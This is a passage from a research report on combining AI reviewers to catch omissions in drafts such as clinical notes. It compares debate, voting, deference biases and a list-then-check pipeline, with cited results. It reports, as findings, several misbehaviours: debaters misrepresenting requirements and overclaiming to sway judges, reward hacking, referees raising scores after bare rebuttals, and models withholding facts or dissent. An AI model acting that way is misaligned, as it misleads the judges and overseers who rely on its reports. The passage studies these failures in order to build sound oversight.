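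The important omissions are those that a model's first review missed. Researchers would count how many of these the same model finds in a second review and how many another developer's model finds. According to the formula, a second reviewer with the same miss rate finds a share (1 − m)(1 − r) of them.

If the benchmark had 500 omissions, which is more than it has now, a first review with a miss rate of m = 0.6 would miss 300. If misses correlate at 0.5 between two runs of the same model, a second run would find 60 of those 300. If they correlate at 0.25 between models from different developers, a second developer's model would find 90. A gap that large would be hard to attribute to chance, and it would justify mixing models if their false-alarm rates were similar. If each found about 60, the buyer might as well run the first model again.

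The researchers could then repeat the test with wrong facts instead of missing ones, to see whether the reviewers' misses correlate more for omissions than for false statements. They could also vary the reviewers' instructions and length limits to see how much of the correlation a buyer could remove without paying for another model.

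## Whether debate between models brings out missing content

Reviewers who work separately can pool only what each found alone. Debate lets them respond to each other, so one model's point might prompt another to add something it had missed, or might expose a gap in the other's review that it would not have disclosed.

Researchers use the word "debate" for two procedures. In consensus debate, models exchange answers and revise them for a few rounds, usually until they agree or a vote decides. In judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed judged debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Judged debate rewards a model for exposing gaps in its opponent's argument, which a model seeking consensus has a reason to overlook.

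### Why an opponent might name the missing item

Suppose model A defends the plan for the urinary infection as complete, and model B argues that something is missing. Only B has an incentive to mention the missing urine test, because doing so wins the argument.

Economists have studied similar contests between lawyers, lobbyists and sellers, who can't forge evidence but can withhold it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between such parties generally doesn't bring out all the relevant information if the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, but that it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe this condition as at least one party wanting the decision maker to know the truth, whatever it is.

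For debate to expose an omission, a debater must know the missing fact, gain by stating it and be able to prove it. The first condition can easily fail. If neither model thinks of the urine test, B will attack something else, such as the length of the antibiotic course, and the judge will never hear about the test.

Both debaters may also have a reason not to mention an omission. Suppose A and B each write a plan, both forget the test, and they then debate whose antibiotic is better. If B notices the gap halfway through, pointing it out would count equally against its own plan, so B may say nothing and leave the judge to choose the better of two incomplete plans. This could happen often, because different developers' models miss many of the same things. Telling B to argue that A's draft is incomplete, instead of defending a rival draft, gives B a reason to mention the gap but doesn't help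 if B doesn't know about the test.

A judge might hope to learn something from B's silence. Let q be the chance that the draft has an omission and p the chance that B would know about it. If B reports every omission it knows of and never invents one, then after B has found nothing to report,

chance of an omission = q(1 − p) / (1 − pq).

Suppose there is a 25% chance that an answer omits something important. If critic B points out such omissions 90% of the time, its silence lowers that chance to about 3%. If B points them out only 30% of the time, its silence lowers the chance only to about 19%, so silence from a critic that often misses things provides little reassurance.

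Adding an opponent can reduce what the first party reveals. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models parties who may or may not have evidence, and who can hide it but not falsify it. If revealing evidence is free, a second party adds its own evidence but doesn't change what the first reveals. If revealing evidence is costly, each party reveals less when it expects more from the other, and the decision maker can end up worse off than with one party, even when the two are opponents. A tight word limit might act as such a cost in AI debates, because each point a debater makes leaves less room for others.

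### Debates about a text the judge can't see

In some experiments, the debaters are certain to know the missing facts. In the usual design, described in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), two models read a long passage and argue for opposite answers to a question about it, while the judge sees only their arguments. This design is the closest that judged debate has come to testing for omissions, because each debater can gain by quoting a part of the passage that the other left out.

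*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used this design. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer correctly, and the judges did even better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. But consultancy was easy to beat, because the consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. On the reading questions, debate did worse than giving the judge the article. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

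Consultancy also shows that a lone adviser can mislead by omission. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human judges in an earlier consultancy experiment made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent with access to the same passage can point that evidence out.

These results apply best to drafts that have a source document, such as a clinical note written from a transcript. Even then, a buyer could give the judge the transcript, and the debaters would only help it find the right lines. The results are weak evidence about treatment plans, because no document lists everything a plan should contain.

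### Debates where the judge sees everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with a version in which a strong model defends its solution without a critic. In the debate, the strong model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic running on the same model says whether it agrees with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct.

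In three of the five tested pairings of a strong model and a weaker judge, the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions) by 14 to 16 points, although one of those gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the failed pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. When there was a critic, the judge tended to summarise its objection instead of testing it.

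The back-and-forth added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a single independent critique provides most of the benefit at a lower cost, which amounts to one reviewer and an integrator. They didn't separate solutions that omitted a necessary case from those with a wrong step.

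Rebuttals may be more useful to weak judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train models and found that an extra rebuttal helped when the researchers weakened the judge. Preliminary tests with the standard judge showed no advantage. The model giving the rebuttal also learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent.

People seem to benefit from debate more consistently than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read either a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or an argument from a single copy, and chose again. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single copy's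 argument made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

Even 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. The participants also saw both statements, so they never had to notice that something was missing.

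### What happens when debaters don't have to prove anything

The most discouraging results come from *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), in which pairs of different models decided whether an AI-written response contained a mistake, which is close to reviewing. One of the three tasks was to check whether a maths problem met every requirement in the instructions, so some of the mistakes could have been omissions.

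The pairs had plenty to offer each other. If a judge had always sided with whichever model was right, it would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better of the two alone. But when the models had to argue opposite sides, the result was 14 to 45 points worse than the better model alone in four of the six pairs. The score was F2, which gives recall more weight than F1 does:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

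where P is precision and R is recall. Debaters misrepresented the requirements and made overconfident claims to win over the judge.

Chen, Niu and colleagues also prove that competition alone doesn't guarantee improvement. In their model, debaters can say anything without penalty, so even an ideal judge may learn nothing about the right answer from their arguments. This is consistent with Milgrom and Roberts, who assume that the parties can prove what they say. A debater's claim that the record lists a penicillin allergy is much more useful to a judge who can check the record than to one who has to take the debater's word for it.

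Their own method is meant to restore that proof. They ask each debater to add points the other has missed and concede points the other has got right, and a program checks the debaters' quotations against the source. Of the three debate methods, only theirs beat the better single model on average over the six pairs.

### Consensus debate compared with a simple vote

Consensus debate often beats a single model, but a vote among several models might do just as well. To separate the effect of debating from the effect of using several models, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks. They compared a vote on the first answers with nine versions of debate, which varied in the number of rounds and in which copies saw which answers.

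| Model | One copy | Best version of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote did better on average for both models, but not on every benchmark. For example, the best debate between Qwen copies scored 81.6% on professional medicine questions and the vote 79.4%. With a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the vote scored 94.3% on school mathematics and the best debate 94.0%, and the two tied at 86.7% on HellaSwag, a test of language understanding.

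If most of the benefit of consensus debate comes from the vote, that is a problem for catching omissions, because the vote discards anything only one model noticed.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each debater keeps a tally of support for every possible answer and adds to it when it hears another debater's answer. Suppose a debater's tally is 3 for the right answer and 7 for wrong ones, and it hears from one peer with the same beliefs. The peer gives the right answer 30% of the time, which raises the debater's share for that answer to 4/11. Otherwise the share falls to 3/11. The expected share is

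0.3 × 4/11 + 0.7 × 3/11 = 0.3,

which is where it started. Individual debaters change their minds, but the group doesn't move towards the truth on average.

This model fixes the possible answers in advance, so it leaves out the main way debate could help with omissions. A reviewer who has forgotten the urine test may see at once that the patient needs it when someone else mentions it. This could happen in one of the team's tests, which used open-ended writing. Five copies of Qwen summarised news articles, and the researchers scored the summaries by how many words they shared with a reference summary. The best score was 0.276 before debate and 0.283 after three rounds, so any new content made little difference to the score.

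Discussion can also lower accuracy. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared the groups' votes before and after two rounds of debate. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test, including all ten groups on common-sense questions. The largest drop, from 40% to 28%, was on MMLU in a group with one Llama and two copies of the weaker Mistral. Models changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

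The group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on school mathematics, so mixing models sometimes helped. All three models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may keep their correct answers more often.

### How agreement can delete an item

Debate can help an item that only one model listed pass a majority vote, but it can also remove that item from every list. Suppose three models each list what a treatment plan needs, and only model B includes the urine test. After the models read each other's lists, B has a 60% chance of keeping the test, and A and C each have a 30% chance of adding it. If they decide independently, there is a 34% chance that at least two of the revised lists include the test, whereas a majority vote before the debate would have dropped it. But there is also a 20% chance that none of the revised lists include it, whereas a union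 of the original lists would have kept it.

Experiments suggest that when one model disagrees with the others, the group usually adopts the majority's answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three that began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that groups of three overrode a correct minority answer in 11.4% of cases and groups of seven in 17.7%, while the share of cases in which a correct minority prevailed fell from 7.9% to 2.5%.

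Mixing developers doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge 600 pieces of code. Before debate, the models were unanimous on only 25% of the pieces, and a verifier could have slightly improved the panel's decisions. After one round of debate, the verifier could no longer change any of those decisions.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, derive a threshold for when discussion can overturn a wrong majority. The rate at which models withhold dissent must be below

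c* = γ / (γ + a),

where γ is the net rate at which models correct themselves and a is the rate at which they internalize a stated answer. If γ were 0.1 and a were 0.3, discussion would fail once models withheld more than a quarter of their dissent.

When only one model has a finding, it is more likely to persuade the others if it can show evidence. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes three models estimating whether a cryptocurrency sale would raise between $1.8 billion and $2 billion. Two put the chance above 90%. The third had the sale's official page, which showed commitments of $276 million. After it explained this, the other two lowered their estimates to 1%. The case was chosen as an example of success, but it meets all the conditions of the disclosure argument.

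### Models that know a fact and don't mention it

A model that holds a decisive fact may not share it. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, wrote 65 tasks in which each group member has some facts that everyone shares and some that nobody else has. In one, four models choose where to send people in an emergency. The shared facts favour the wrong destinations, and the models can identify the right one only by combining their private facts. Nobody tells them that their information differs.

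Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single models that had all the facts. The groups tended to agree on a choice before members shared their private facts.

On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 scored 3.7% in ordinary discussion and 92.6% when the researchers put everything each model knew into its first message. They scored 80.0% when each model instead stated one or two relevant facts and a reason the favoured option might be wrong. The models could use the missing facts once these were stated, which favours collecting each reviewer's complete list before discussion starts.

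Telling one of four GPT-4.1 models to dissent raised accuracy from 23% to 49%, but the same instruction lowered accuracy from 89% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Counting the facts that survive each round

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual facts through debates between models, whereas most debate studies record whether the final answer is right. The researchers split the background to a disputed question into short facts and marked those whose omission could change how someone judges the question. They then gave each model some of the facts and a starting position, and had another model check which facts appeared in the answers after every round.

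The table shows the share of these critical facts that still appeared in at least one model's answer, for 1,044 questions based on news stories. Each group consisted of copies of one model, and every copy received all the others' answers.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |

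The models' answers had included nearly all of these facts before the discussion. The losses were smaller on a second set of questions about personal moral disputes, where GPT-4.1 kept 46.5% after three rounds and the other two models kept more than three quarters.

This is the most direct evidence that discussion removes content, but it probably overstates the problem for reviewers. The models were debating a yes-or-no question, which a good short answer can settle without repeating every fact. A fact missing from round 3 is also still in the record of round 1, so an integrator could find it there unless it receives only the final answers.

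Wan and colleagues also measured only one side of the account. The researchers supplied all the facts at the start, so the count couldn't include anything useful that the discussion prompted a model to think of. To know whether debate helps find omissions, one needs both numbers:

found at the end = found at first + gained − lost.

Suppose a set of drafts has 100 known omissions and the reviewers' first lists include 50 of them. If the reviewers add 8 and drop 15 during debate, their final lists include 43, fewer than the 50 they would have had by combining their first lists. If an integrator keeps every omission listed in any round, the total is 58. The reviewers might have found some of the 8 without debate, so a control group should reread the drafts without seeing anyone else's list. If rereading adds 6, only 2 of the 8 are due to debate.

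The same experiment could test judged debate by having one model argue that each draft is complete and another that it isn't. Researchers would count how many real omissions and how many false ones the judge accepts, and compare both counts with those from a single critique of the same length. They could also give the document that reveals the omission to both debaters, to one or to neither. If debate finds omissions only when a debater has the document, money would be better spent on getting the right documents to reviewers. If debate finds more omissions than the single critique even when neither debater has the document, that would be the first good evidence that arguing helps models think of what is missing.

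## Reviewers that defer to the author or to each other

Debates lose findings partly because models defer to each other too easily, accepting another reviewer's position without good reason. A reviewer can also defer to the author in this way, even without a debate. Both kinds of deference can hide an omission.

Several biases can keep reviewers from reporting that the plan for the urinary infection lacks a urine test. A reviewer may point out the gap, then withdraw the point when the author replies that the plan is complete (sycophancy, or deference that aims to please). If the plan has two headings, treatment and follow-up, a reviewer may check what is under each without asking whether there should be a third for tests. This is anchoring, in which the first information a reviewer receives has too much influence on its judgment. A reviewer that would have written the same plan may see nothing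 wrong with it (self-preference). A reviewer that listed the test may drop it after seeing that two others didn't (conformity).

Researchers have measured all of these, but mostly through wrong answers, safe-or-unsafe verdicts and overall scores, so the evidence about missing content is indirect.

### Giving way to a confident reply

Scientific peer review is a good place to look for sycophancy because authors can reply to criticism. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), an AI referee criticised and scored papers, then received a confident, automatically generated rebuttal with no new evidence. The referee raised its score for 81% of the papers and lowered it for none, with an average rise of 0.53 points. Rejected papers gained about as much as those chosen for oral presentation, the top tier.

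*ReviewerToo* (2025) also found that AI reviewers did worse after rebuttals, and suggested sycophancy as a possible cause. Human reviewers seem more selective. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that scores at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, were more likely to rise after rebuttals that gave evidence than after vague ones.

There is some evidence that a referee's score and its list of faults change together, although a referee could raise its score and still list a missing control experiment. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026), when guidance about scoring led a model to replace a score that was too low with a higher, more accurate one, the review typically also described more strengths and fewer weaknesses.

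Reviewers should sometimes change their minds when an author objects. But a bare assurance that nothing is missing is very weak evidence, because an author that has forgotten the urine test will usually give the same assurance. Suppose a quarter of drafts have an omission, and authors vouch for 90% of the complete drafts and 80% of the incomplete ones. The assurance then lowers the chance of an omission only from 25% to 23%.

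### Anchoring on an earlier verdict

The closest experiment to a test of how reviewers respond to an assurance of completeness is about code security. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code and changed only the text around it. They told the models in one prompt that an automated security analysis had marked the code SAFE, and in another that it had marked the code VULNERABLE. The main test set had 435 vulnerable samples in C and C++ and 435 harmless counterparts. The table shows how many percentage points each model's rates rose or fell when the label was VULNERABLE instead of SAFE.

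| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +40.9 | +44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +27.7 | +24.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25.4 | +20.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +9.2 | +9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9.4 | −13.5 |

Compared with a neutral prompt, the SAFE label alone lowered Claude's detection rate by 12 points and Qwen's by 18. Even the VULNERABLE label lowered GPT 5.2's detection rate for real vulnerabilities, by 9 points relative to the neutral prompt.

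The two columns are close in every row. Across all the team's tests on this code, each extra point of detection came with about one extra point of false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier warning can be a good reason to look harder, but looking harder at harmless code shouldn't produce more false alarms. The labels changed how often the models called code vulnerable without making them better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code.

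Some of these vulnerabilities are omissions, such as a missing check, but the team grouped them by how much reasoning they take to find. Detection shifted with the label by 19.7 points for flaws that needed more reasoning and by 12.6 points for easily recognised ones. Both groups include omissions, such as failure to release memory among the easily recognised flaws and poor checking for exceptional conditions among the harder ones.

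An AI's judgment of one finding can also anchor its judgment of the next. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI that assessed other reviewers' comments and decided that one reviewer was discussing the wrong paper. It then gave nearly the same reasoning for every later comment from that reviewer, including some that plainly concerned the right paper. An integrator that reads a whole list of findings could make the same mistake and dismiss a real omission because of a silly complaint earlier in the list.

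None of these experiments varied the draft's outline. If a one-word label can change detection by 10 or 20 points, a full set of headings may well have an effect too, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### Favouring text like one's own

A judge that gives its own answers higher marks may be biased, or its answers may simply be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by comparing the judge's marks with trusted ones, called gold judgments:

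self-preference = judge's score for its own answer − gold score for that answer.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that every reviewer model it tested gave higher average scores to papers written by models than to papers written by people, but higher scores alone don't prove bias.

Self-preference also varies a lot. In *UDA* (2025), judges scored their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did. As in Goel and colleagues' tests, the preference can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge text about images and found a bias in favour of the related model in nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family. That is a reason to choose a reviewer from another family, but it won't help if the reviewer is lenient with every model. In *Play Favorites* (2025), most of the average scores that judges gave to any model's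 output were between 0.90 and 1.0.

Models are also worse at correcting their own mistakes than identical mistakes from elsewhere. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which presented the same errors both ways, models failed on average to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from outside. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to correct 41.4%. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" cut the rate by 89.3%, so the models evidently knew enough to correct the errors. The design depends on planting a visible error, and omissions may not produce a similar effect.

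A preference for familiar text can also produce false alarms. Chen and colleagues had a Qwen model write tests for code and kept only the test sets that accepted a known correct program. Those tests wrongly rejected 1.0% of other correct programs written by Qwen models, but 6.4% of correct programs written by models from three other families. The tests required incidental features that Qwen's programs tended to share. A reviewer from another developer might likewise call a sound draft incomplete because it would have written the draft differently.

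### Conforming to other reviewers

Conformity is easier to measure because studies of debate record each model's answer before and after it sees the others'. *The Cost of Consensus* used teams of ten copies of a small model. In the worst combination of model and test, copies adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time. The teams also discarded correct answers, so the share of questions that at least one copy had answered correctly was up to 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the team got right.

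Seeing just two other answers produced high conformity, and conformity increased when the first answers were more varied. This is a problem for ensembles, since the reason to use one is to get varied answers.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, on common-sense questions. When only one debater began with the right answer, both agreed on it in the end in 14% to 20% of cases. Pairing the two different models was hardly better than pairing two copies of Qwen. Another model scored how much each debater echoed the others, and debaters with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often (a correlation of 0.902). The scoring instructions may account for some of this, because they count changing an answer to match others as a sign of sycophancy.

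Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested whether models follow an answer because of its content or its source. When two copies of the same model disagree, neither answer deserves more trust on average, so each copy should switch about as often as it stands firm. On professional medicine questions, Qwen2.5-32B switched to the other copy's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Without labels showing which answer was its own, it switched 51.2% of the time and kept its own 48.8% of the time. The labels pushed models towards the other copy's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test.

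All three experiments set a right answer against a wrong one. When the other reviewers omit an item, they leave it off their lists and don't have to argue for anything wrong. It is unknown whether leaving an item out sways a reviewer as much as stating a wrong answer does.

### Testing deference on a planted omission

No published experiment seems to test directly whether deference makes reviewers miss omissions. Fox and colleagues' damaged and complete notes would also suit this test. A reviewer would examine every note twice in separate sessions, once without comment and once with a line from the author: "I have checked this note against the transcript and nothing is missing." The complete notes would show how the assurance affects false alarms.

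Suppose the reviewer names the missing fact in 60 of 300 damaged notes without the assurance. With the assurance, it misses the fact in 20 of those 60 but names it in five others. If the assurance made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about four times in 1,000. If false alarms fell just as much, the assurance would have made the reviewer report fewer omissions overall without making it worse at telling damaged notes from complete ones.

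The same notes could help separate the causes. To compare sycophancy, anchoring and conformity, researchers could attribute the assurance to the author, to an earlier automated check or to two other reviewers. To test for self-preference, they could use drafts written by the reviewer's own model and by another developer's model. To see how much the draft's outline affects where reviewers look, they could leave the heading "Allergies" empty in one version and remove it in another.

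### Reviewers that invent gaps

Critical reviewers find some faults that aren't there, so telling reviewers to be more critical is an imperfect remedy for deference. In Chen and colleagues' synonym test, the complete lists had three to eight words, so accepting the largest Qwen model's unsupported additions, which averaged 5.46 per list, could double their length.

In another of Shahriar and colleagues' tests, one prompt asked models to verify that code followed secure coding guidelines and another asked them to identify potential violations. The second prompt raised detection by an average of 19.6 points and false alarms by 18.3. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, false alarms rose more than detection, by 23.4 points compared with 16.9.

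Asking about completeness can have the same effect. Fox and colleagues ran two nearly identical prompts on MEDEC, the collection of medical texts that contain wrong statements but no omissions. One asked the reviewer to check accuracy, and the other to check both accuracy and completeness. Adding completeness raised the share of flawed texts flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but also the share of sound texts flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. When the researchers set each prompt's cut-off to give a 10% false-alarm rate, both prompts caught the same share of errors.

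A harsher verdict doesn't mean that the reviewer has found the fault. On nine vulnerable samples, GPT 5.2 changed its verdict from safe to vulnerable when the prompt named a senior security engineer as the author. It identified the flaw in only two of them and got two more partly right. One of the flaws it missed was an omission in the code, which never checked an input file for duplicate names and could crash as a result. GPT 5.2 instead reported a pointer problem that didn't exist, and a study that counted only verdicts would have recorded this as a success.

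### Hiding names and softening claims

In Choi and colleagues' debates, removing the labels reduced Qwen2.5-32B's harmful switches (from a right answer to a wrong one) on the medical questions by 64.3%, but reduced its useful corrections by only 14.9%. If two copies of a model debate and each is equally likely to be the one that is right, removing the labels is a net gain unless useful corrections were originally more than 4.3 times as common as harmful switches. The questions were multiple-choice, so the experiment doesn't measure a false-alarm rate.

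The evidence for hiding the author's credentials is less favourable. With five open models, crediting code to a new junior developer instead of a senior security engineer raised detection by an average of 18.4 points and false alarms by 19.1. Most of the shift came from trust in the engineer. In four of the models, crediting the engineer lowered detection to 7 to 17 points below the neutral level. Hiding the credentials should recover those detections, but would probably raise false alarms by a similar amount. The three commercial models changed much less. *UDA* reports that large models favour their own answers more when they can't see the names, so anonymity may even strengthen this bias.

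Toning down an earlier verdict also helps. Replacing the label SAFE with a statement that the code had "passed" pre-merge checks cut the loss of detection from 18.4 to 4.6 points for Qwen3 Coder and from 12.0 to 2.3 for Claude. Changing a good result to a bad one raised Claude's false alarms by 12.9 points with the softer wording, compared with 32.4 with the explicit labels. If the reviewer doesn't need the verdict, leaving it out is simpler.

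### Separate reviews, dissenters and training

Collecting reviews before any discussion prevents reviewers from conforming to each other as they list problems. In *The Cost of Consensus*, copies of a model that revised their answers alone did at least as well as copies that debated, and the debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Collecting reviews separately doesn't reduce false alarms, so someone still has to sort the findings. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* recommends judging each finding independently, or resetting between findings, so that one bad comment doesn't affect how the rest are judged.

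Assigning a dissenter did little in Yao and colleagues' experiments. They gave debaters instructions ranging from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker" and tried every combination. For two copies of Qwen on common-sense questions, the best of 45 combinations scored 83.9%, compared with 83.6% without the instructions. For Qwen with Llama, the best of 81 scored 82.1%, compared with 81.0%. Picking the best of so many results exaggerates these gains. The instruction to dissent that helped groups of GPT-4.1 share their private facts also made groups of Gemini perform much worse. None of these tests measured false alarms, which a reviewer required to disagree would have to raise when a draft is complete.

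There is even less evidence on training models against sycophancy. *Beyond the Surface* reports that a judge's post-training data affects its self-preference. Shahriar and colleagues found that open models were about six times as susceptible as commercial ones to the author's credentials and 2.4 times as susceptible to an earlier verdict. They suggest that commercial training may help, but the two groups differ in many other ways. GPT 5.2 found fewer real flaws after a correct VULNERABLE label, which also suggests a risk of overcorrection. No study seems to have measured how training against sycophancy affects a reviewer's detection of omissions or its false alarms.

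Another approach is to let the reviewer be critical and then have it revise its list of concerns. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) tested this on AI reviews of scientific papers, starting from a reviewer that raised about 17 concerns per paper. Revision removed 4.7 concerns per paper and cut the rate of major unjustified criticism by 7.4 percentage points. The share of real issues covered fell by only 0.3 points, which could be chance. Chen and colleagues' models failed at a similar task, filtering their own lists of synonyms. This may be because a reviewer can check its concerns against the paper, whereas those models had nothing to check their synonyms against.

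## Listing what should be there before reading the draft

Anchoring, self-preference and deference to the author all depend on the reviewer having seen the draft or someone's opinion of it. In enumerate-then-check, one model first reads only the source, such as the transcript of a consultation, and lists what the draft should contain. A model then checks the draft for each item. This replaces the vague question "is anything missing?" with specific ones, such as "does the note record the penicillin allergy?"

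Listing what should be there before reading the draft was the only change that let the GPT-family reviewer that Fox and colleagues mainly used detect omissions in clinical notes at a tolerable false-alarm rate. New wording, repeated runs and automatic prompt-writing failed under the same tight limits.

### One missing allergy, step by step

Suppose a patient tells the doctor about an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and the AI scribe leaves it out of the note. One of the damaged notes in Fox and colleagues' benchmark has this omission. Their pipeline would handle it in four steps.

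1. Extract. Claude Opus 5 reads the transcript and writes a numbered list of clinically important facts, each with a supporting quotation. It never sees the note, and a program stops the run if any of the note's text turns up in the prompt. The list averages 39 facts, and one of them is the allergy.

2. Audit. GPT-5.5 compares the list with the transcript and deletes duplicates, unsupported facts and details that nobody would expect in a note. That leaves about 38 facts, which it grades as critical, supporting or peripheral. A fact is critical if getting it wrong could change the patient's care or create a safety risk, and the written rubric gives drug allergies as an example.

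3. Check. GPT-5.4 receives the note and the list, but not the grades, which might affect how hard it looks for each fact. It marks every fact as fully present, partly present or absent, and here it marks the allergy absent. GPT-5.5 then searches the note again for the absent facts. It can overturn a verdict only by quoting words that a program then finds in the note.

4. Apply a rule. If any critical fact is absent, the pipeline flags the note. The clinician sees the missing allergy, its grade and the patient's words from the transcript.

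If the note also left out the patient's occupation, which the audit would probably grade as supporting, that alone would not raise a flag.

The second search in step 3 seems unnecessary. It overturned 79 of 299 "absent" verdicts in one test but hardly changed how well the pipeline separated damaged notes from complete ones.

### The same procedure in a single prompt

The other successful method is the fact-listing prompt that GEPA wrote. It tells the reviewer to mentally list the important facts in the transcript, check the note for each, and then check the note's statements against the transcript. Under the original limits, the reviewer flagged 23.0% of notes with omissions and 21.9% of complete ones with this prompt. With a reasoning budget, it became the best detector in the study. The reviewer scores each note from 0 to 10, and the team flags a note if it scores below 10 in at least two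 of three runs.

The table compares both methods with the best of the eight ordinary reviewer designs.

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary reviewer, eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% | $0.036 |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Evolved prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 per run |

The pipeline caught 39.7% of omissions the benchmark grades as critical, and the evolved prompt caught 58.9%. Both still missed most omissions overall, but their flags are much more reliable than the ordinary reviewer's. If one note in five had an omission, about 69% of the pipeline's flags and 60% of the evolved prompt's would be on notes with omissions, compared with 24% of the ordinary reviewer's.

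At these prices, the evolved prompt costs about a tenth as much as the pipeline. If several notes come from the same consultation, the pipeline can reuse its list and grades, which lowers its cost to $0.14 per note, and the evolved prompt then costs about a third as much. However, the evolved prompt's $0.046 covers one run, and the detection rate in the table comes from a majority vote of three runs, which would cost about $0.14. Single runs flagged 38.6% to 41.0% of notes with omissions, with false-alarm rates of 6.2% to 9.8%.

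If a false alarm costs $5 to dismiss and one note in five has an omission, each omission caught costs about $11 with the pipeline and $5 with three runs of the evolved prompt. The pipeline would be cheaper per catch only if a false alarm cost more than about $31. But the pipeline's false alarms should be quicker to dismiss, because each flag names a fact to look for. The evolved prompt calls for a list of problems as well as a score, but the team used only the score.

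Another drawback is that the pipeline doesn't look for invented content. A note with a made-up finding can still contain every fact on the list. The pipeline ranked a note with added or altered content below the sound version 66% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 79% to 94% for the ordinary designs. Anyone using it would need a separate reviewer for accuracy. The evolved prompt checks for both omissions and invented content, and scored 98%.

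### Why the list alone isn't enough

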